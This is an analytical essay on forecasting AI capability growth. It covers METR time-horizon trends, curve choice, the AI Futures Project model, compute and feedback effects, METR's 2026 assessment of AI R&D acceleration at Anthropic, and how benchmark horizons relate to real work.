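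The 12-hour estimate was somewhat weaker evidence against the logistic curve than it looked. METR had changed its tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the logistic's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at five to seven hours, and the lowest corrected estimates in METR's March audit put Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over five. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* also warns against reading much into this one model, since METR's tests can't distinguish some models that plainly differ in ability. But by November the frontier was at about a work week, which is too far above seven hours for a correction of that size to close the gap.

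The exponential's forecast was also too low. Seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes gives less than three hours for February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was more than four times that. The product of two logistics was still close to METR's exponential at that date, so the new measurement gave little reason to prefer one over the other, but it was evidence of faster growth than either implied. Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and soon found the ones for software engineering "much too conservative".

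#### METR's objection and the reply to it

METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. A little algebra shows how different. If an exponential has reached *E* hours, a logistic with the same early growth and a ceiling of *L* hours has reached

*E / (1 + E/L)*

Suppose *E* is 12 hours. The logistic is then at 11.9 hours if its ceiling is 1,000 hours, and at 10.7 hours if its ceiling is 100. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so measurements this imprecise can't distinguish the two curves. Yet the logistic with the 100-hour ceiling never reaches a month of work, while the one with the 1,000-hour ceiling reaches it about four weeks after the exponential.

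The best reply available to Ge and colleagues is that the same objection applies to the exponential. An exponential is a logistic with an infinite ceiling, and METR's data support that ceiling no better than one of 1,000 hours. They point out that METR's paper showed only the linear and hyperbolic alternatives and dismissed the others without publishing numbers. They add that anyone who forecasts a steady exponential is implicitly predicting a supply of new breakthroughs, which nobody can guarantee.

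This reply rightly shows that a forecaster should leave some room for a ceiling, but it doesn't help decide where the ceiling is, and forecasting the date of a slowdown requires that. Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The title of the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a much stronger claim. The abstract of that version also calls for stricter ways of evaluating AI forecasts, which would be useful whoever is right about the curve.

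### Doublings that keep getting shorter

By contrast, the AI Futures Project gave substantial weight to shrinking doublings in its model of when AI might become superhuman. It published the model in April 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario in which this happens within a few years. One version of the model extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the level of a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave 45% weight to the shrinking-doublings curve with *d* at 0.9 and 10% to growth slower than exponential. The median initial doubling time was 4.5 months.

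In June a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long critique of the model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* addresses the objections one at a time. It readily accepts one, that very different curves fit the past data equally well but give different forecasts.

Another objection is that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The time until that date is T/(1 − d), which is 45 months with the model's values and gives a date early in 2029. It seems absurd that the date would be the same whether today's AI can do tasks of 15 minutes or of 15 nanoseconds.

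The AI Futures Project answers that anyone who changes the starting horizon must also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, they must have been harder when horizons were shorter. By this rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon is 36 doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon. Its next doubling would take about 16 years, and it would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This removes the absurdity, but the date still depends on *T* and *d*, which are both uncertain. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had changed its estimates to 5.5–6 months for *T* and 0.92 for *d*. Those small changes put the infinite horizon 69 to 75 months away instead of 45.

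titotal also ran the model backwards and found that the superexponential version missed the horizons of past AI models. The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug in the part that represents AI speeding up AI research. Fixing the bug alone delays the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, along with a few smaller ones, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

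#### Why expect *d* below 1?

The AI Futures Project now thinks 45% was too little weight to put on superexponential growth. It bases this on two conceptual arguments rather than on the recent speed-up, which it considers weak evidence.

One argument for a faster-than-exponential curve assumes that an AI system will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never becomes infinite, so growth would have to be faster than exponential at some point for the system to arrive on a finite date. Kwa and colleagues have made the same argument. It is valid, but a forecast without a view on AGI cannot assume that such a system will arrive. The argument also doesn't establish when the faster growth would begin, which could be next year or long after AI reaches the level being forecast.

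The other argument is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes. Going from a 1,000-year task to a 2,000-year task should therefore require little that is new, whereas going from one minute to two may require many separate pieces of knowledge. To quantify this, one of the forecasters guessed how hard various jumps are. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied a *d* of about 0.93, and comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 0.7. These guesses imply that no single value of *d* fits all task lengths, though the response says they are not strong evidence.

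*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* objects that tasks can be long for two reasons. Some need an insight that a weak system never finds, while others just have many steps, so a system that occasionally makes a fatal mistake will eventually make one. If the chance of a fatal mistake is *q* for each hour of human work a task contains, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is (1 − q)^t, and the 50% horizon is about 0.69/q hours. Halving *q* therefore doubles the horizon. If developers halve *q* at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially, and it is infinite only if *q* reaches zero.

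The AI Futures Project gives a partial answer to this with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times faster than normal, and so can attempt a task 100 times while an ordinary coder attempts it once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, which is enough for an 80% horizon at any task length. This works only if the attempts are independent and the coders can recognise a correct result. Those assumptions are reasonable for a program with a good set of tests, but much less so for a year-long research project.

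#### How far one parameter moves the date

The measurements so far can't determine *d* precisely. For example, curves with *d* at 0.92 and 0.96 can both start at GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 and reach Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. The first passes 2.6 minutes in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and becomes infinite in February 2029. The second passes 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and becomes infinite in November 2034. Both March 2023 values fall within METR's 95% interval for GPT-4, which is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes.

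An exponential through the same two endpoints gives 11 minutes for March 2023, well above that interval. The full series is therefore some evidence of acceleration. But an exponential whose growth rate changed in 2024 would explain this just as well, and it never becomes infinite. The scale is also uneven between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found, and the frontier was in that range when growth seemed to change.

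In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that this one parameter, *d*, can put the AI Futures Project's date for AI that automates coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives similar results for superintelligence, using a newer version of the model. With the default settings, raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 delays the date from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match the AI 2027 scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 delays the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

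*d* matters much less for nearer levels. This table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and uses a first doubling of 123 days and a work year of 2,000 hours.

| *d* | 167 hours | 125 work years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | February 2027 | February 2028 | May 2028 |
| 0.92 | March 2027 | January 2029 | April 2030 |
| 1 | May 2027 | December 2030 | Never |
| 1.08 | July 2027 | August 2034 | Never |

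The dates for a month of work span five months, which is less than the uncertainty in the starting value alone. The dates for 125 years of work span six and a half years, so a single published date for that level depends mostly on the forecaster's view of *d*.

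## Deciding whether to model the causes of progress

A curve fitted to release dates uses time as a proxy for everything that makes AI models better. This worked well from 2019 to 2025 because those causes grew steadily. If one of them slows down or speeds up, the curve will keep predicting the old pace until enough new models have come out to change the fit.

A forecaster can instead relate capability to its inputs and then forecast the inputs. The main ones are training compute (the computing power used to train a model), algorithmic efficiency (how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute) and research labour. Companies order chips and build data centres years ahead, so compute is often easier to forecast than capability. But forecasters can't tell from the historical record how much each input contributed, because they all rose together. A regression on models from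 2019 to 2025 would fit about equally well whether it attributed most of the progress to compute or to algorithms. To separate their effects, a forecaster needs either cases where one input changed and the others didn't, or a theory of how the inputs interact.

### When compute growth halves

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used both. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. This gives

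*horizon growth = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)*

where *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, comes from running experiments, which use compute of their own, *E*:

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows *λ/β* times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, every term on the right of the first equation is proportional to that rate, and so is horizon growth.

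Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for *λ/β* from earlier work on OpenAI. With compute growing 3.8-fold a year, these values reproduce the old seven-month doubling time:

1. Compute doubles 1.93 times a year.
2. Algorithmic efficiency doubles 0.95 × 1.93 = 1.83 times a year.
3. Effective compute therefore doubles 3.76 times a year, and the time horizon doubles 0.454 × 3.76 = 1.71 times, or once every seven months.
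4. If compute growth halves, to just under a doubling each year, each of these numbers halves too, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months.

If the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and compute growth halves a year later, a 167-hour horizon arrives in July 2029 instead of April 2028, a delay of 15 months. A 2,000-hour horizon arrives in September 2033 instead of May 2030, a delay of 40 months, because more of the doublings needed to reach it come after the slowdown.

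The model leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which gives a doubling time of a little under 13 months.

Testing the model requires AI systems that differ in compute but share their algorithms. The test used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained several sizes with the same recipe. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute). The evidence is thin, because it covers only two families and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The line also flattens somewhat at the top. If that flattening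 is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years rather than two.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Compared with the simple trend, the slowdown in the forecast delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80% success.

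Those dates assume the seven-month doubling time. At METR's newer figure of 3.6 months, the frontier passes 167 hours in mid-2027, before the slowdown projected for 2028, so the slowdown would mainly delay more distant levels. Whitfill and colleagues also rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI faster and faster without additional compute. In their basic model, compute is the bottleneck and labour, whether human or machine, makes no difference.

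### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI's own research labour was already making a difference. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

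- Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with well-specified goals. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.
- AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study. METR calls this a guess, and thinks that other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.
- Faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR is confident of this.

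The published estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

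Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to model the causes of progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR had only restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

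#### A jump, a steeper slope or a late arrival

Critics soon pointed out that the public data could also show a single jump followed by the old pace, because Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that one could argue this from the public models alone, but thinks that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

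A jump can also come from one unusually large model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic used more compute than its trend implied, in which case progress would later slow again. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explanation for the whole year.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a rival explanation of Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 that is harder to dismiss. Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and the change looks much the same. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before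 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's, and it would also explain why the estimate falls when other developers are included. But METR's claim about AI is about why progress was *still* fast in October 2026, a year after it sped up, and the evidence for that claim is redacted. For now, a forecaster can treat the faster pace as fairly well established and its cause as unsettled. The cause matters because AI doing more and more of the research would be a reason to expect further acceleration, while a late gain from reinforcement learning would not.

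### How much faster the research itself must go

Speed-ups in coding, research and overall progress are different quantities. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) reasoned that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree. A forecaster who multiplied the capability trend by eight would be treating the increase in code as an equal increase in overall progress.

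Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from progress to labour. In the worked example above, effective compute doubled 3.76 times a year, with 1.93 of those doublings coming from compute. To double that rate to 7.52 without faster compute growth, algorithms would have to supply 5.59 doublings a year instead of 1.83, about three times as many. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

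Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that only labour changed. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

*labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45*

and finds that allowing for extra R&D compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. For example, suppose that software progress is 2.6 times as fast as before. If labour did it alone, labour must have risen 5.7-fold. If R&D compute is also three times what the old trend would have provided (an invented figure), it contributes a factor of 3^0.45, or 1.6, and labour needs to have risen only 2.3-fold.

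This doesn't contradict METR's finding on compute, which concerns training runs, not experiments. It also partly defends the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which total R&D compute drives progress. But Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, and only Anthropic's figures could show how much of this it actually did.

### What the AI Futures Project did with the estimate

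The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define that arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

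Most of the methods extend a recent trend and leave out any further speed-up from automation. One of these trends is in research taste, the skill of choosing promising directions and experiments.

| Method | Further speed-up from automation | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste improves in a straight line | Left out | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in research labour grow exponentially | Left out | Mid-2028 |
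| Anthropic's automation of R&D tasks continues on trend | Left out | Late 2027 |
| Each index point adds more speed-up than the last | Left out | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumed to sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Modelled | February 2027 |

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible histories, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. Lifland and colleagues took the median date from only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Feedback explains only part of the five to seven months between February and the summer. The rest comes from the starting point, because AI in the selected runs usually had better research taste by September 2026 than the simple extrapolation assumes.

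The surviving runs are also rare. Even with the settings Daniel Kokotajlo used less than three months earlier for the team's most aggressive forecast, fewer than 4% of runs would have reached a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. Filtering works well when the model contains the true explanation and only its settings are uncertain. If the model is missing something, the surviving runs match the data for the wrong reasons, and the later dates they predict are unreliable.

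A probability of 4% means odds of 24 to 1 against, so someone who fully trusted the earlier forecast would need evidence 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it to reach even odds. An estimate with most of its evidence removed may not be that strong. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been wrong, and they looked for the fault in its parameters and structure but reached no firm answer. The speed-up surprised others too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, although six weeks before METR's assessment Anthropic had itself estimated at least 1.5 times.

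The model gave later dates when Lifland and colleagues added another data point, also requiring runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026. Those runs accelerate more slowly than the typical run that reaches 1.7-fold in November.

All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A forecaster who takes no view on AGI can't simply adopt that date, because the milestone is defined by a judgement about replacing people rather than a score on a stated measure, and the date is based partly on considerations outside the models.

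### Whether the feedback strengthens itself

A speed-up from AI could level off, or each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a still more capable model.

The equation for algorithmic efficiency turns this into a condition. Hold all compute fixed. Suppose that labour has weight *α* in research effort, and that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency brings *φ* doublings of AI research labour. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(αλφ − β), and it rises as *A* rises only if

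*φ × α × λ/β > 1*

If the product is below 1, AI labour grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and progress slows unless compute keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.67 for *α* and 0.95 for *λ/β*. With those values, the product exceeds 1 only if *φ* exceeds 1.57, which means research labour must almost triple with each doubling of efficiency. With Tadepalli's labour weight of 0.55 instead of 0.67, it must nearly quadruple. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of *φ*, and the weights are also rough.

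Davidson thinks METR's findings show that capability raises research labour much more than he had believed. He changed his mind less about whether labour can replace compute. The pace of progress has doubled without hitting a compute bottleneck, which he takes as evidence against the strictest versions of the bottleneck view, but a bottleneck could still appear later. His inference assumes that only labour growth had accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that experimental compute rose as well, the past year is a weaker test of what labour can do without more compute. Davidson concludes that self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely but "still could go either way". Even without it, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times faster.

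### Forecasting with and without feedback

A forecaster who extends the calendar trend assumes that AI's contribution to progress will neither grow much nor fade, because the recent data already include whatever speed-up AI has provided so far. Modeling the feedback instead means choosing values for *φ*, *α* and *β*, and deciding where the process stops. Those choices come close to a view on AGI, which this kind of forecast is supposed to do without.

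The case for leaving feedback out is strongest for capability levels a few doublings away, because feedback has little time to build up. The calendar trend also has few adjustable numbers, so other people can easily reproduce it and see when it fails. Causal models have a mixed record even over short periods. The AI Futures Model did not predict the speed-up that came within three months. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November still works out at tenfold a year. Relying on the prediction could not have improved a 2026 forecast, though it may still prove correct, since 2027 remains and an average over several years would be slow to show a change.

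Forecasters have reason to model feedback because a trend fitted to calendar time leaves out changes they can already see. If AI is doing a growing share of AI research, the trend will tend to give dates that are too late, and a known bias is worth correcting even roughly. The same reasoning applies to limits on chips, power and money, which tend to make the trend's dates too early. A forecaster who models only the automation of research corrects just one of these two biases.

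Publishing both versions shows readers how much the forecast depends on the choice. The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. In its two alternatives, horizon growth halves or doubles immediately, a deliberately abrupt change.

| Assumption | Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback doubles the pace | 1.8 months | March 2027 | September 2027 |
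| The calendar trend continues | 3.6 months | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| Slower compute growth halves the pace | 7.2 months | February 2028 | April 2030 |

The three dates for a month of work are within a year of each other, and a company planning for 2028 could act on any of them. The dates for a year of work span more than two and a half years, so a forecaster does better to publish all three with their assumptions than to average them. Averaging would require a probability for each row, which the data don't provide.

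Keeping the two versions separate also helps the forecaster avoid counting the same speed-up twice, which would happen if they included Anthropic's reported pace in the fitted trend and then added a factor for AI assistance.

### Signs that a calendar trend has broken

A single model far above the trend line is weak evidence that the slope has changed, since it may be a lucky measurement or an unusually large training run. A gap between the models and the old trend that widens with every release is better evidence, because after a one-off jump the gap would stay the same size.

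The METR data show how long it takes to detect a change in trend. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, and dividing by METR's factor of 1.9 gives about 15 for the earlier trend. The two lines separate by 14 points a year. After three months the gap is 3.5 points, roughly the margin of error on one model's score on the public index. After six months it is 7 points, which is hard to attribute to one bad measurement. A forecaster who also allows for a jump needs longer, because they must estimate both the jump and the slope from the same few models. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper trend.

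Several kinds of data would make a break more convincing:

- The gap appears on measures that don't share their tasks, and on tests that are far from saturated. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.
- Models from more than one developer move off the old line. If only one company's do, it may be catching up.
- Developers report how much compute they use for training and for experiments. Faster progress with unchanged compute growth points to better methods or more research labour, while a slowdown that follows a fall in compute growth is what Whitfill and colleagues predict.
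- Discoveries outside the benchmarks speed up too. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in public records of new results in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, in a note listed by METR.

Before the next models arrive, the forecaster should write down a test for when to stop relying on the existing calendar trend. One workable rule is to keep the trend until three frontier models in a row, from at least two developers, fall outside its 80% range on the same side. The forecaster then refits the line with a break, publishes the old and new forecast dates together, and examines the inputs to find out why the trend changed.

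## Correcting for the gap between tests and real work

METR's trend, extended from 40 hours in November 2026, reaches a month-long time horizon in June 2027. That date applies to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained software problems that a program can score. Employers care about the work their own staff do, and AI agents have so far done much worse at that. To predict when agents will reach a given time horizon on real work, a forecaster has to estimate how much shorter their horizon is there than on tasks like METR's, and whether that gap is changing.

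### Why the two horizons differ

The people METR times start out knowing little about the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR thinks its timings probably overestimate how long an expert would need. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon in contractors' hours could be from 40 minutes to 2.4 hours in the maintainers' hours.

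AI agents lack the same background knowledge. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails when AI had a one-hour horizon and most emails take far less time. He went through emails he had received and found that an AI system would usually have lacked some information, such as what people had said in an earlier conversation or what he wanted. Giving it that information might mean recording conversations around the office, which creates privacy problems that a better model wouldn't solve.

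Real tasks are also messier. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as an environment that changes mid-task, and gave each task one point per feature. For each extra point, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 points. *The length of horizons*, a LessWrong post that discusses these results, points out that METR had no very messy tasks to test. Even so, no model in the original data succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

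Automatic scoring misses some failures. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. It bases this on a 2025 comparison in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. Fixing code that had passed would have taken another 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

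*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, reports a similar result for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software fixes. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. If they rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, the rate of usable changes could never exceed 50%, so no fixed multiple would convert the 50% horizon for passing tests into a 50% horizon for usable work.

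#### The cost of checking

How reliable an agent has to be depends on how long people take to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours, briefing the agent and checking the result takes *c* hours, and the person redoes the whole task whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is

*c + (1 − p) × t*

Delegating a task to an AI agent saves time only if the agent's chance of success, *p*, is greater than *c/t*, where *c* is the time spent briefing and checking the agent and *t* is the time the task takes without AI. For a three-hour task with 45 minutes of briefing and checking, the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time. At 23%, the person spends an average of 3 hours 4 minutes, slightly more than without AI. At 46%, they spend 2 hours 22 minutes. This assumes that the person catches every failure. If some failures go unnoticed,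 or if a single failure would do serious harm, even an 80% success rate may be far too low. Ho thinks that real tasks often require 95% or more.

#### When tests understate usefulness

A person working with an agent can correct it partway through, which METR's tests don't allow. People can also run several agents at once, and each usually works faster than a person.

Some very long projects suit AI unusually well. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. Such projects come with a precise specification, so the agent doesn't have to work out what its user wants. If most of a firm's work is like this, the measured horizon may need little correction, or may need to be adjusted upward.

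### Tests of judgement and of real work

The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November 2026 update applies to tasks that a program can score. Kinniment and colleagues also gave models AI research tasks that require judgement, where progress is much harder to express as a number.

One of these tasks was designing AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, but the models have clearly improved. Newsroom America reports that models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

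METR had already seen the same contrast in a single model. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. But METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

In the November 2026 trial that Hong described, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its employees' work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of those employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

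GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of Epoch AI's standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although their ECI scores are nearly the same. A correction measured on one company's models may therefore be wrong for another's. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so replacing the human graders with AI would probably have made the gap look smaller. Neither average is a success rate, and neither shows how long repairs would take, which could be a day even for a report that meets 82% of the standard.

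Researchers can't yet predict the gap from a description of the task, so a forecaster has to measure it on the work in question. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That seems plausible, but *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several hypotheses about what makes tasks hard for AI and found little or no support for any of them in METR's data. It attributes this mostly to the data and the method of analysis.

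### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on real tasks, in two reports. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains the method. An AI classifier judges whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

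The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. Without help, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

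With differences that large, the average can rise even if the agents haven't improved. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of work, and checks on training runs grow from 10% of the total to 40%. The average success rate then rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI reported in September that monitoring runs had become a notably larger use of agents. It also reported that researchers were delegating more complex tasks, which would lower the average. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

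If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, we could use the two success rates to calculate how fast the horizon grew, because in METR's curve the odds of success are proportional to the horizon raised to the power of the slope.

1. The odds rose from 23:77 to 46:54, a factor of 2.85.
2. With a slope of 0.6, as for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose by a factor of 2.85^(1/0.6), or 5.7. That is 2.5 doublings.
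3. Over the seven months from March to October, each doubling took about 2.8 months. With a slope of 1, each took 4.6 months.

By this calculation, horizons on OpenAI's real tasks grew about as fast as METR's 3.6-month trend, though from a much lower level.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar data. He compares horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks by converting ECI scores into METR time horizons, all at 80% success. When he matches the models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Google's internal horizon is based on the published documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

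The ratios are even larger when Naam uses the best model available anywhere. He puts the frontier's 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times the one for Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

A single curve can produce both a 12-minute 80% horizon and 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. If agents succeed 80% of the time at 12 minutes and 46% of the time at 2.8 hours (the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale), the slope is 0.58 and the 50% horizon is about 2.1 hours. That slope is almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's on METR's tasks, so the low 80% horizon doesn't by itself show that success on real work follows a different kind of curve.

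#### The choice of index

Critics told Naam that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Converting it to hours does add error, but by the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a three-point mistake on the public index changes the time horizon by a factor of about 1.6, which can't explain a factor of 33. Naam also compares the internal data with the original AI 2027 scenario, where the ratios are 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. Because that scenario assumed accelerating growth, those ratios reflect its forecast of progress as well as the difference between tests and work.

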